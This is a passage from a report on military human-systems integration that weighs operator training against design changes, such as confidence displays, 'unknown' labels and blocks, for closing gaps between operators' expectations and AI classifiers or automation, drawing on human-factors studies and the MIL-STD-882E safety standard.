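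### Letting operators experience failures

Operators who know that a system can fail may still not check it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus first-hand experience of failure. They taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to check it. Half the students then practised with an aid that worked perfectly, and the other half with one that missed two of ten faults. The researchers made sure that the second group noticed the misses.

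In the test, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in practice. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training, but in a war that first failure could kill someone.

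The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid diagnosed a fault wrongly, and 74% of the students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. Students who were given wrong diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

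Trainers have to rehearse each kind of failure separately, because practice with wrong labels might not help operators notice a vehicle the classifier missed or a video feed that has frozen.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 students to test whether the effect lasts through a run of correct diagnoses. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis early on. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Of the 44 students who had not seen the early error, nine (20%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two (5%) of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. The longest sessions lasted only about two hours, so the experiment can't show whether one bad experience makes people more careful for months.

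Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the information without taking it in. Telling them to check more often would not have helped.

A review of earlier research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice uncritically. The experiments support this if it means that training can't eliminate the problem. But a fall from 20% to 5% is large, and a programme that dismissed training because some errors remain would lose a real benefit.

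Experiencing failure seems to teach drivers too. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, drivers used adaptive cruise control in four simulator sessions. One group met only routine edge cases (situations at the limits of what the system can handle), and the other also met rare ones. Both groups' understanding improved, and ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* reports that drivers who met the rare cases understood the system better.

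The effect on trust is less consistent. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that drivers' mental models became more accurate after the system failed, while their trust stayed the same. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust fell sharply after the first failure and recovered only slowly. Trainees who see the classifier fail once in five exercises, when it fails once in 1,000 cases in the field, might therefore start discarding good labels. Trainers should tell them that failures are far more common in the exercises than in the field.

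### Practising hard cases instead of drills

An army board that investigated the 2003 Patriot shootdowns criticised the crews' training for relying on "rote drills". *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) sets out the Army Research Laboratory's alternative.

They accept that drills suit jobs with a fixed order of steps, such as setting up the equipment. An air battle has no fixed order, because what an operator should do next depends on what is happening, and several courses of action can lead to the same result. Someone could pass the test for every separate task and still not know how to fight the battle. Automation also leaves operators with little to do on a normal day, so ordinary work doesn't build the skills they need when the automation fails.

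Hawley and colleagues recommend deliberate practice, in which trainees work through scenarios that force them to make the important decisions. Afterwards an expert explains why each decision was good or bad. Trainees have to be free to make mistakes so they can learn from them. The free play that helps testers discover unexpected uses is much less useful for training, because nobody corrects the players.

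Hawley and colleagues warn that adding the events of 2003 to the course as surprises would not be enough. If every course includes a friendly aircraft labelled as an anti-radiation missile, crews will learn to spot that case and treat it as one more drill. They also estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, who start to recognise it. Trainers therefore need many variations, such as a broken transponder one day and a false track or a dead data link another.

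Crews also need to know how reliable the automation is, what makes it fail, and in which situations those causes arise. They could then trust it in some situations and question it in others. Trainers can teach this only if testers have tested the system past its limits and found out why it failed. Even then, Hawley and colleagues were unsure that well-prepared operators could adjust their trust so precisely from one situation to another.

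All this takes time. Hawley and colleagues cite estimates that expertise in a complex job needs 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice, depending on what counts as an expert. They also compare how long it took to qualify for three similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot operator | About 8 months for officers, 9 for enlisted soldiers |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months, including time in a unit |
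| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

The comparison suggests that US Patriot training was short, but it can't show that longer training would have prevented the shootdowns. Israel and the air traffic service also select their trainees differently and test them during training. The laboratory bases its case on research into expertise and observations of Patriot units, and its report includes no trial comparing crews trained with drills to crews trained with difficult scenarios. The laboratory's case has some independent support from the Navy. After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy spent more than ten years on research and also concluded that operators must practise adapting their decisions and that crews must train as teams.

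In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) turned the argument into a practical guide for battalion trainers, which they wrote after watching the unit prepare for the PDB-6 test. The guide builds on one battalion's certification programme, which moves from basic to advanced skills and then maintains them with further training.

### Why training wears off or fails

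People lose skills they don't use. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined earlier studies in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* and found almost no loss immediately after training, but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then score lower than about 92% of people did at the end of training. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones. Recognising a rare AI failure is a mental skill that operators seldom get to use, so it is likely to fade quickly. Israeli Patriot operators take regular practical exams, and anyone who fails comes off alert duty automatically.

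Staff turnover removes trained people. Suppose all 24 operators in a unit attend a briefing on the classifier in January, half of them move to other jobs during the year, and their replacements get only the handbook. If the unit forms two-person crews at random the following January, only about one in four will have two members who attended the briefing. Hawley and colleagues suggest treating the operator's job more like that of the army's warrant officer pilots, who stay in flying jobs throughout their careers.

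Some decisions leave operators too little time to apply their training. The students in the life-support experiments could open several displays before accepting a diagnosis, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have had less than 10 seconds. Practice can help operators recognise a suspicious label sooner. But if a second check takes 15 seconds and a missile would arrive in 10, they can't finish the check in time, however well they have learned it.

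Other errors have no pattern to teach, as in the version of Bansal and colleagues' game that players could not learn. An algorithm like Mozannar and colleagues' would not find one either. If a classifier fails on one picture in 1,000 for no visible reason, the best advice for every cluster of pictures is to use the AI's answer, and operators who follow it will accept all the errors. A software update can also remove a pattern that operators have already learned.

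### When training is likely to work

Training is most likely to close a gap that trainers can explain in a sentence or two. A test team can check a draft explanation with little effort by giving it to a few representative operators and asking them to predict what the system will do in cases they haven't seen. If they still predict badly, the system's behaviour is probably too complicated to explain that briefly or the explanation is wrong.

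Operators must also be able to see the cue when they need it. They can learn to distrust the label on a vehicle that is visibly half hidden, but they can't tell that the winning label scored only 0.36 if the screen doesn't show scores. Similarly, no course could have taught the Tornado's airmen to react to a warning that the cockpit may never have shown.

Operators need enough time to recognise the cue, check and act. Testers can measure this by staging the failure in a simulator and comparing the time trained operators take with the time a real mission would allow. The operators should have their normal workload, because a check that takes five seconds in a classroom may take 20 during a raid.

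Finally, the unit has to be able to repeat the practice. It needs a simulator that can reproduce the failure, enough variations to stop trainees memorising the answers, and instructors who can explain the mistakes. It also needs time for regular refreshers and for training newcomers before they go on duty.

Training can fix one of the two gaps in the earlier air-defence example, but it may not fix the other. Trainers can correct the crews' distrust of the gun advice in one sentence, everyone can tell when it is night, and crews can practise with recorded raids until they trust the advice. The false belief about aircraft that send no identification signal is just as easy to explain and rehearse, but a crew with 20 seconds to decide may have no other way to find out whose aircraft it is.

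## What can a design change fix?

Training does not change the air-defence adviser, so a crew with 20 seconds to decide still sees a definite label on an aircraft that has not identified itself. Engineers could make the screen show that the aircraft sent no signal, how sure the software is of its label, and an explanation. They could also make the software withhold the label, as crews already expect it to, or stop it recommending a weapon until headquarters has checked for friendly flights.

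Some design changes, such as displays and explanations, affect only what the crew sees. Others change what the system does, for example by having it withhold labels, or who does the work, for example by adding a check at headquarters. These usually cost more, but they depend less on a crew noticing and interpreting something under pressure. Any design change can also give operators something new to mispredict.

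### Showing how sure the system is

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 80% of the time can't tell which 20% of its advice to reject. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display meant to help pilots make that judgement. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. The researchers told half the pilots only how reliable the aid was overall, and showed the other half a continually updated measure of its confidence.

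The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, so the display seems to have helped them recover from bad decisions as well as avoid them. Each group had only 15 pilots, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the pilots were experienced professionals in a realistic simulator, so they represent military operators better than online workers do.

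Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied an aid for telling friends from enemies. A unit on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a unit on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose unit has failed. Bryant (2009) reports in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian defence project behind the study, that participants found it hard to estimate how reliable the aid was. Once the researchers told them how reliable it was, they relied on it appropriately.

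A later experiment in the same project compared ways of showing reliability. Participants distinguished targets better when a symbol faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined the identification with its reliability than when the two appeared separately. For the school bus classifier, this favours fading the label over putting a percentage in a corner of the screen.

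Choosing the figure to display is hard because the right figure depends on how many of the soldiers a patrol meets are enemies. Suppose 10% of friendly soldiers fail to reply, no enemy ever replies, and no civilians are present. If half the soldiers one patrol meets are enemies, 91% of the silent ones are enemies. If only one in ten of the soldiers a second patrol meets is an enemy, the figure falls to 53%. A display set to 91% would be dangerously wrong for the second patrol, even though the device works exactly as before.

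### When the confidence figure is wrong

A confidence figure is calibrated if labels marked 90% are right 90% of the time. The raw scores of neural networks often aren't calibrated. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) corrected this problem in a text classifier with isotonic regression. Engineers using this method run the model on examples with known answers and fit a curve from raw scores to the share of correct answers, with the constraint that the curve never falls as the score rises. If a vehicle classifier is right on 150 of 200 test pictures with raw scores near 0.95, the screen will show about 75% for that score.

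The correction is reliable only for pictures like those in the test set. If the test set contained no buses, a school bus could get a raw score of 0.98 as a missile launcher and still have a high corrected figure. The display would then create a new gap, because an operator who had learned that every label is a guess might take the high percentage as proof that this label is correct. An enemy who knew what raises the figure could also exploit it.

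Testers should therefore check the displayed confidence figures separately in each important condition. Checking that "95%" is accurate to within about three percentage points takes around 200 independent labels, so ten conditions would need around 2,000. A programme that can't collect that many could show a few broad levels of confidence instead, and mark which conditions are untested.

### Showing a plan's reasons and uncertainties

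When software proposes a plan, operators need more than a confidence percentage. One approach, the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, divides the information into three levels: the proposed plan, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome, including how uncertain that prediction is.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested displays of this kind with people directing several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as a backup. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because the software did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent. Every participant used three displays. The simplest showed the plans, the next added reasons, and the fullest also added uncertainties, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect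 speed."

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the results. The figures for the simplest display follow from the gains it reports:

| | Plans only | Plus reasons | Plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants accepted plan A when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Participants rejected plan A when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |

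Showing reasons helped participants accept good advice, and showing uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad advice. Neither addition increased workload or slowed decisions. Participants using the fullest display still accepted 19% of the wrong plans, although they had the information they needed to reject them. Operators would probably do worse with plans whose flaws nobody can see.

Giving people more information doesn't always help. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a 2017 study for the US Army Research Laboratory by Wright, Chen and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while software suggested route changes. When they could see only their current route, they were less likely to accept bad suggestions if the software gave its reason, such as dense fog ahead. When the software added a further detail, which according to Bhaskara was the age of the report behind that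 reason, they went back to accepting more bad suggestions. An hour-old report of fog is ambiguous because the fog may have cleared.

In a second experiment, participants could also see what was happening on the suggested route, and the software's reasons made little difference to complacency. A test team that finds operators accepting bad routes should therefore check whether the operators can see the hazards themselves. If they can't, improving the map may help more than having the software explain its reasons.

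Bhaskara reviewed five such studies and found no consistent answer about how much information a display should show. In one of them, adding predicted outcomes and reasons improved situational awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

A design can avoid crowding the screen by warning operators only when they seem to trust the system too much or too little. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada propose detecting and correcting poorly calibrated trust instead of providing continuous transparency. This approach suits a classifier whose accuracy changes with the weather. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, also stress that people must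 adjust their reliance as performance fluctuates. But software can detect poorly calibrated trust only if it has some estimate of its own accuracy at that moment.

### Explanations make people agree

Explanations are supposed to let people notice when an AI's reasoning makes no sense. In many experiments people scored higher when the AI gave explanations, but those scores don't show that the explanations helped people spot bad reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that in every earlier study they reviewed, the AI alone would have beaten the human-AI team. In one, people spotted 51% of fake reviews, the AI 87% and the team 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it will raise their scores, whether or not they understand it.

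The researchers therefore ran experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from law school admission tests. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. All the AI-assisted groups saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For logic questions, it was a short argument based on a test preparation book.

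On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which was not significantly different. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

The average did not change, but explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone could spot these mistakes, and the researchers suspect that such obvious errors taught participants to be wary.

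The study also tested a display that showed evidence against the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was low. In one example, the AI wrongly judged a review positive with 62.7% confidence, and the screen highlighted both the most positive and the most negative sentence. This made people agree less often with low-confidence answers, but it did not significantly improve their final decisions. People who doubt an answer still have to find the right one. Explanations written by an expert didn't significantly help with the reviews either, although participants liked them.

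For a weapon, the harm from this outweighs the benefit, because agreeing more often with correct labels may save a few seconds, while agreeing more often with wrong ones can kill people. The participants also learned after every review whether they were right. Operators rarely do, so explanations might mislead them for longer. But most military tasks need more expertise than reading a beer review, and experts may be better at spotting a bad reason.

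Explanations can also give operators a false mental model. If a screen highlights a vehicle's wheels each time the classifier correctly identifies a missile launcher, an operator may conclude that the classifier is reliable whenever the wheels are visible. But the highlights show what mattered in those pictures, and the classifier may use something else in the next one. In a 2026 experiment by Schuff and colleagues, heatmaps made a classifier seem more predictable without helping people predict it, which suggests that operators would not notice their mistake.

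Testers can look for this with a prediction test on new pictures, but a test of an explanation should also measure operators' decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues warn that people's ability to guess a model's output is a misleading guide to how well they will decide with its help. An operator might correctly predict that the classifier will call a bus a launcher and still not know what the vehicle is.

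### Choosing a more predictable algorithm

None of these displays changes the system's behaviour. The CDAO holds in its human systems integration framework that interface design alone can't make a complex, unpredictable system understandable, so the choice of algorithm matters too. If a classifier fails on one picture and succeeds on another that looks the same, there is no simple rule for a screen to show, and an accurate display of the classifier's workings would be as complicated as the classifier itself.

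Engineers can instead choose a model whose errors follow a pattern. Players in the Marvin game learned to reject the AI's answers on small circles, but did not learn to catch errors scattered across all kinds of object. Suppose model A makes 50 errors in 1,000 labels, with no visible pattern, and operators catch 20% of them. Model B makes 70, nearly all on half-hidden vehicles, and operators catch 70%. Operators then miss 40 of model A's errors and 21 of model B's. Model B is safer as long as operators catch more than about 43% of its errors, although they will also spend time checking half-hidden vehicles that it labelled correctly.

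A programme that chose by accuracy alone would buy model A. To compare the two fairly, testers need to have representative operators use each model before the programme commits. Engineers can also make errors more regular by adding a written rule outside the network, such as one that shows "unknown" whenever less than half of a vehicle is visible. The rule will discard some correct labels, and it needs a reliable measure of how much of the vehicle is visible.

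Designers can also make the system do what operators already expect. The drone that switches to vehicle B after losing vehicle A could wait for A to come back instead. That would remove the mismatch, but the drone would lose its target if A had driven off another way. The change may also create a new mismatch for operators who had learned the old behaviour. Rushby's repairs to the autopilot showed how easily this happens, so engineers need to check the new version against operators' beliefs from the start.

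### Letting the system decline to answer

For the school bus, the obvious design change is to add the "unknown" label that the operator thought the classifier could return. The simplest version withholds any label whose confidence falls below a threshold. This reduces coverage, the share of cases in which the system gives an answer.

The AI judged 50 beer reviews and was right on 42, or 84%. It was right on 24 of the 25 it was most confident about. If it had answered only those, its accuracy would have risen to 96%, but its coverage would have fallen to half, and people would have had to judge the other 25 unaided. The AI was right on 18 of those, so withholding its answers would have improved the overall result only if people got more than 18 right, and reviews that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people.

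Where to put the threshold depends on the costs. If p is the chance that a label is right, L is the loss from a wrong label and c is the cost of withholding one, the system should show the label only when

p > 1 − c/L

If a wrong label is 20 times as harmful as a withheld one, the threshold is 95%. If it is 300 times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 99.7%, and a classifier might then label almost nothing in bad weather. Withholding a label can also do great harm. During a missile raid, the crew may not have time for an extra check, so a threshold that suits a quiet night would be far too strict. But a threshold that changes with the mission is a hidden mode, and operators who don't know which setting is in force would misread both the labels and their absence.

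A confidence threshold also won't catch a bus that the classifier labels a launcher with a score of 0.98. A high score may mean only that the object looks more like a launcher than like anything else on the classifier's list. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a method that combines evidence and allows for the possibility that the object's true identity isn't on the list. The method is meant for targets beyond the horizon, where evidence is often sparse.

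In a transferable belief model, each source can put some of its belief on "any identity", which represents ignorance. Suppose one sensor puts 0.6 on "launcher" and 0.4 on "any identity", while another puts 0.7 on "truck" and 0.3 on "any identity". The software multiplies each pair:

| | Second sensor: truck (0.7) | Second sensor: any identity (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **First sensor: launcher (0.6)** | Contradiction, 0.42 | Launcher, 0.18 |
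| **First sensor: any identity (0.4)** | Truck, 0.28 | Any identity, 0.12 |

A method that assumed a complete list would share the 0.42 among the other results, which would raise "truck" to 0.48. A transferable belief model can keep the 0.42 as a sign that a sensor is wrong or that the object isn't on the list. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* requires the software to convey this kind of ignorance to the warfighter. The display would still have to turn 0.42 into something a busy operator can use, perhaps "sources disagree". If both sensors mistake the bus for a launcher, there will be no contradiction to report.

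Whichever method engineers use, when a system sometimes shows "unknown", operators may reasonably assume that its other labels are correct. The design change makes the original operator's belief true in most cases, but also makes it more convincing in the cases where it is still false. Testers should therefore rerun the prediction test with objects that get past the threshold.

### Blocking, confirming and reassigning

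Engineers can also stop operators from using a system where it performs badly. The repaired 737 MAX software has a limit of this kind, as it activates only once for each event. The vehicle classifier's accuracy falls from 91% at 1,250 metres to 50% at 1,500, so engineers could switch off its labels beyond 1,250 metres. At 1,500 metres, this would remove one correct label for every wrong one. At 1,300 metres, where accuracy might still be 85%, it would remove nearly six correct labels for every wrong one.

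A block works only if the system can detect when it has left the tested conditions. Range is easy to measure, but unfamiliar camouflage is harder to detect. The block can also surprise operators. If a label vanishes as a vehicle drives away, they may think that the classification has changed or that the vehicle has gone. The screen should show why the label vanished and ideally warn them beforehand. Engineers can stop the label flickering at the limit by switching it off at 1,250 metres and restoring it only when the vehicle is within 1,150.

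A milder limit requires the operator to confirm each action, as Patriot's Weapon Safe function does. This works best when confirmations are rare. In an invented example, a classifier labels 200 vehicles a day and gets two wrong. An operator who has to confirm all 200 will nearly always be right to press "yes", and might soon catch only 10% of the errors, or one every five days. Now suppose the system asks only about the 20 least certain labels, which include three-quarters of the errors. An operator who checks these properly and catches 60% of those errors would stop about one a day, more than four times as many with a tenth of the confirmations.

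The drawback is that confident mistakes go unchecked. For the most serious actions, a better safeguard is to have operators name the vehicle before they see the AI's label. If the two answers differ, the system prompts for a second view. This takes longer than pressing a button, but operators can't do it by habit, and they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

That design already changes the division of work. Deeper changes give each task to whoever has the information for it. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the software's plans failed because they did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent. A display could list what the software had left out, or the operator could enter the intent before planning starts. Entering it beforehand would remove the cause of many bad plans, but the operator might then assume that the software had applied an instruction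 correctly when it had misread or dropped it. The software could reduce that risk by displaying its interpretation of the instruction.

Automating more of the task isn't a safe default. Bhaskara notes that people supervising several uncrewed vehicles can lose track of the situation, rely too much on the automation and lose skills. The review also describes researcher Joseph Lyons's proposal that a robot should sense when its operator is tired or distressed and recommend more autonomy, or take control if safety requires it. This might help an overloaded operator, but it would also change who is in control when the operator is least able to notice, which is how mode confusion starts. The Navy moved in the opposite direction after the McCain collision by returning to physical throttles.

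### When a design fix is likely to work

Design is most likely to close a gap when the system can detect the situation in which operators go wrong. The air-defence adviser receives no identification signal, so it can easily flag that fact or withhold the label. If a classifier's confidence is low when it is wrong, engineers can display that confidence or set a threshold on it. If its confidence is as high when it is wrong as when it is right, rearranging the screen won't show operators which outputs are wrong. Engineers would then need a different model, another sensor or a limit that doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence.

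The programme also needs the right to change the part that causes the gap, and the data to change it well. Retraining a classifier to recognise school buses requires pictures of school buses from the cameras and angles it will use. Pictures of a vehicle that an enemy has kept hidden may not exist. A programme may be unable to alter a commercial language model, but it can change the software around it, for example to block certain requests or check a report's arithmetic with a calculator program. Such software can't correct a poor judgement about an enemy's intentions.

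Operators must be able to use a design change in the time they have. A confidence display that improves decisions in a quiet simulator may go unread during a raid, whereas a block takes effect even if nobody looks at the screen. Testers should compare the old and new designs under a realistic workload, include cases in which the new feature fails, and repeat the prediction test with operators who didn't help develop the new design.

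Sometimes the missing fact is nowhere in the system. If a friendly aircraft's transponder has failed, the data link is down and no one has sent the flight plans, designers can make the adviser show that the aircraft's identity is unknown, but no display or algorithm can identify it. They can only add another source of information or decide in advance what the system will do without one. If it holds fire, it protects the friendly aircraft but leaves the base exposed to an enemy aircraft that also sends no signal.

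## How should one choose between training and design?

The CDAO's framework gives no criteria for this choice, but the military has long had a general rule for hazards. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a programme should eliminate a hazard if it can. Otherwise, it should reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, by working through an "order of precedence" that ranks kinds of measures from most to least effective, with training in the last group.

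### The order of precedence

The order has five steps, shown here with an example of each for the school bus classifier:

| Step | What the programme does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate hazards through design selection | Chooses a design or material that removes the hazard altogether | Keep the classifier's labels out of targeting |
| 2. Reduce risk through design alteration | Changes the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe | Add an "unknown" label |
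| 3. Incorporate engineered features or devices | Adds something that interrupts the events leading to a mishap | Block fires until a second sensor has identified the vehicle |
| 4. Provide warning devices | Alerts people to a dangerous condition or event | Sound an alarm when the winning score is low |
| 5. Incorporate signage, procedures, training and protective equipment | Teaches people to avoid the danger, or shields them from it | Brief operators that every label is a best guess |

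A programme moves down the list when the higher steps aren't feasible or leave too much risk. Each step down generally leaves more for a person to do. If the labels never reach the targeting screen, nobody can act on a wrong one. An alarm works only if the operator notices it and responds in time, and a briefing works only if the operator remembers it without a reminder on the screen.

For hazards that could lead to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, programmes should avoid relying on step 5 alone. This is only advice, but it means that a briefing alone is a poor answer to a gap that could kill many people. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, an edition from before 2000, already put procedures and training at the bottom of a shorter, four-step list.

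The order doesn't settle every case. The current standard also requires programmes to estimate how much each possible measure would reduce the risk, and to weigh its cost, feasibility and effectiveness. An alarm that gives false warnings all day could easily do less good than an hour of practice, although alarms rank one step above training in the order.

The ranking is less dependable for learned systems, because the effects of a design change are harder to predict. An engineer who fits a guard over a saw blade knows what the guard will do, but retraining a network to recognise school buses may make it worse at recognising fire engines. A speaker at a 2023 conference held by NDIA, a defence industry association, pointed out that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. For AI, the strongest design measures are often in the ordinary software around the network, such as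 the block in step 3, because engineers can read and check that software.

### Trading training against people and engineering

DoD Instruction 5000.95, the department's policy on human systems integration, seeks to balance seven domains rather than rank them. Three cover the workforce: manpower (how many people the system needs), personnel (their aptitude and experience) and training. The other four are how well the equipment suits its users, health and safety at work, protection from attack, and living conditions. According to the Department of War's *Human Systems Integration*, the domains depend on one another, and human systems integration includes making trade-offs among them and with other parts of the design.

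Besides training and design, a unit can change its manpower or personnel. It could add a second operator to check labels, or give the job only to experienced imagery analysts. These may be the quickest remedies if the people are available, but they rarely are.

The instruction treats training, staffing and engineering as things to trade, so a programme could accept a worse screen in return for a longer course. The safety standard puts design first, so the programme should fix the screen. The sensible way to reconcile them is to choose according to the kind of gap. For a safety-critical gap, the programme should follow the standard's order of precedence and make trade-offs only among options that leave an acceptable risk. For a gap that affects only performance, such as the air-defence crews' distrust of gun advice at night, there is no strong reason to prefer design, and the programme can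 choose whichever remedy gives the best result for the money.

### Design first, and the objections

The main argument for a design fix is that it reaches every operator. A threshold built into the system works for operators who missed the briefing, joined last week or have been awake for 20 hours. A design fix also gives the work to a few engineers who have months to get it right, instead of to hundreds of operators who may have seconds.

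Delay may be a stronger objection to design changes than cost. Suppose a gap causes 0.5 serious losses a year. A design change would cut that by 90% but take two years to arrive, while training would cut it by 60% almost at once. A programme that waits for the design change can expect one loss during those two years and 0.05 a year afterwards, against 0.2 a year with training. The design change leads to fewer total losses only if the system stays in service for more than six years. Training now and redesigning later is better than either alone, with 0.8 expected losses over ten years, compared with 1.4 for design alone and 2 for training alone.

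Design changes can also remove useful capability. Switching off a classifier, for example, is the surest way to stop it misleading operators, but they also lose its useful output. Changes can introduce new errors too, as Rushby found when repairs to an autopilot created new mismatches. Patriot crews needed more training to operate the system's post-war software than the army's standard provided, so a programme that redesigns a system to save on training may have to pay for both.

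Urgent need can also justify using training first. If a base is under attack by drones this week, its commander may reasonably prefer an AI adviser with a known flaw and a one-hour briefing on it to no adviser at all. Once the emergency is over, urgency no longer justifies leaving the design as it is.

### Doing what people expect, or explaining why not

Researchers in robot planning have described a similar choice mathematically. A robot plans with a model of its task, and the person watching it has a mental model of the robot. If the two differ, the robot's best plan may look like a mistake. The robot can then behave more as the person expects, which the researchers call explicable behaviour, or keep its plan and correct the person's model with an explanation. The first option is a design fix. The second is closer to training, although the explanation is given at the moment of action and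 covers only one plan.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe software that can mix the two. It looks for the plan and explanation that minimise

length of explanation + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the cheapest plan)

The length of an explanation is the number of separate corrections to the person's model. After those corrections, the chosen plan must be the best one according to the person's model. The constant α sets how much weight the designers give to wasted effort. When α is zero, the software picks whatever plan needs the least explaining, however inefficient it is. When α is large, it picks the most efficient plan and explains it as much as necessary.

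In one demonstration, a robot has to photograph a spot in a damaged building, and its commander has a map from before the disaster. The route the commander expects is blocked. The robot can clear rubble from another corridor and explain one change to the map, or take a quicker route through collapsed walls and explain three. If its radio link is poor, clearing the rubble might be better because the robot would have less to explain.

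Chakraborti and colleagues tested the idea on 27 people, who looked at routes on a map and judged whether each was the best available. These were the average costs:

| Type of plan | Corrections to explain | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Closest to what the person expects | None | 16 |

On average, avoiding explanation altogether nearly tripled the cost of the plan, while a single correction saved almost half of it. With these averages in the formula, the fully expected plan is best when α is below about 0.13, the balanced plan is best between 0.13 and 0.5, and above 0.5 the robot should take its lowest-cost route and explain everything. The averages come from different sets of maps, so the thresholds are only a rough illustration.

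Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was the best one on their own map, even though asking lost them points. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route. So even when a system does what operators expect, they may not recognise that it has. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, which suggests that no single value of α would suit a whole unit.

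The method assumes that the software has access to the person's mental model and that the person can work out the best plan from it. It also slows down as the models diverge. On one test problem about a robot bartender, the search took 19 seconds with two differences between the models and about 93 minutes with ten. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book from this line of research, applies the same balance to other measures of how understandable a robot's behaviour is.

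The formula includes a penalty for giving an explanation but not for the harm that follows if the operator misunderstands or forgets it, which is an important omission for a weapon.

### Paying once or paying every time

A robot that takes a longer route to avoid surprising people travels the extra distance on every trip. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) compares this repeated effort with the effort of changing the surroundings once.

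In one example, customers expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, but it can't, so it goes around them. Nothing the robot can do would match that expectation. The restaurant could instead put up two barriers, so that anyone would expect the robot to go around. This corrects the expectation without changing the robot or the customers' instructions. A military unit can sometimes do the same, for instance by closing a road near its own base to civilian traffic so that the classifier has to identify only vehicles on its list, but the unit can't do this on roads it doesn't control.

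The researchers try to minimise how much the robot still surprises people, the cost of the change, and the effort the robot needs to work in the new surroundings. They include the robot's effort because a robot locked in a cage would be predictable but could not do its job. When a robot has many tasks, there may be no set of changes that suits them all. The designer may then have to change the surroundings for some tasks and rely on explicable behaviour for the rest.

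They also allow for surprise fading with repetition. A customer who has watched the robot go around the tables many times may stop noticing. If each trip caused 90% as much surprise as the one before, 100 trips would add up to only about ten first-time surprises. Barriers that cost as much as 30 first-time surprises would then be a waste of money, although they would be worth buying if the surprise never faded.

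Kulkarni and colleagues' reasoning also applies to military systems if testers count harm instead of surprise, because harm may not fade as surprise does. An operator who has grown used to a drone switching vehicles could still order a strike on the wrong one.

### A break-even for training and design

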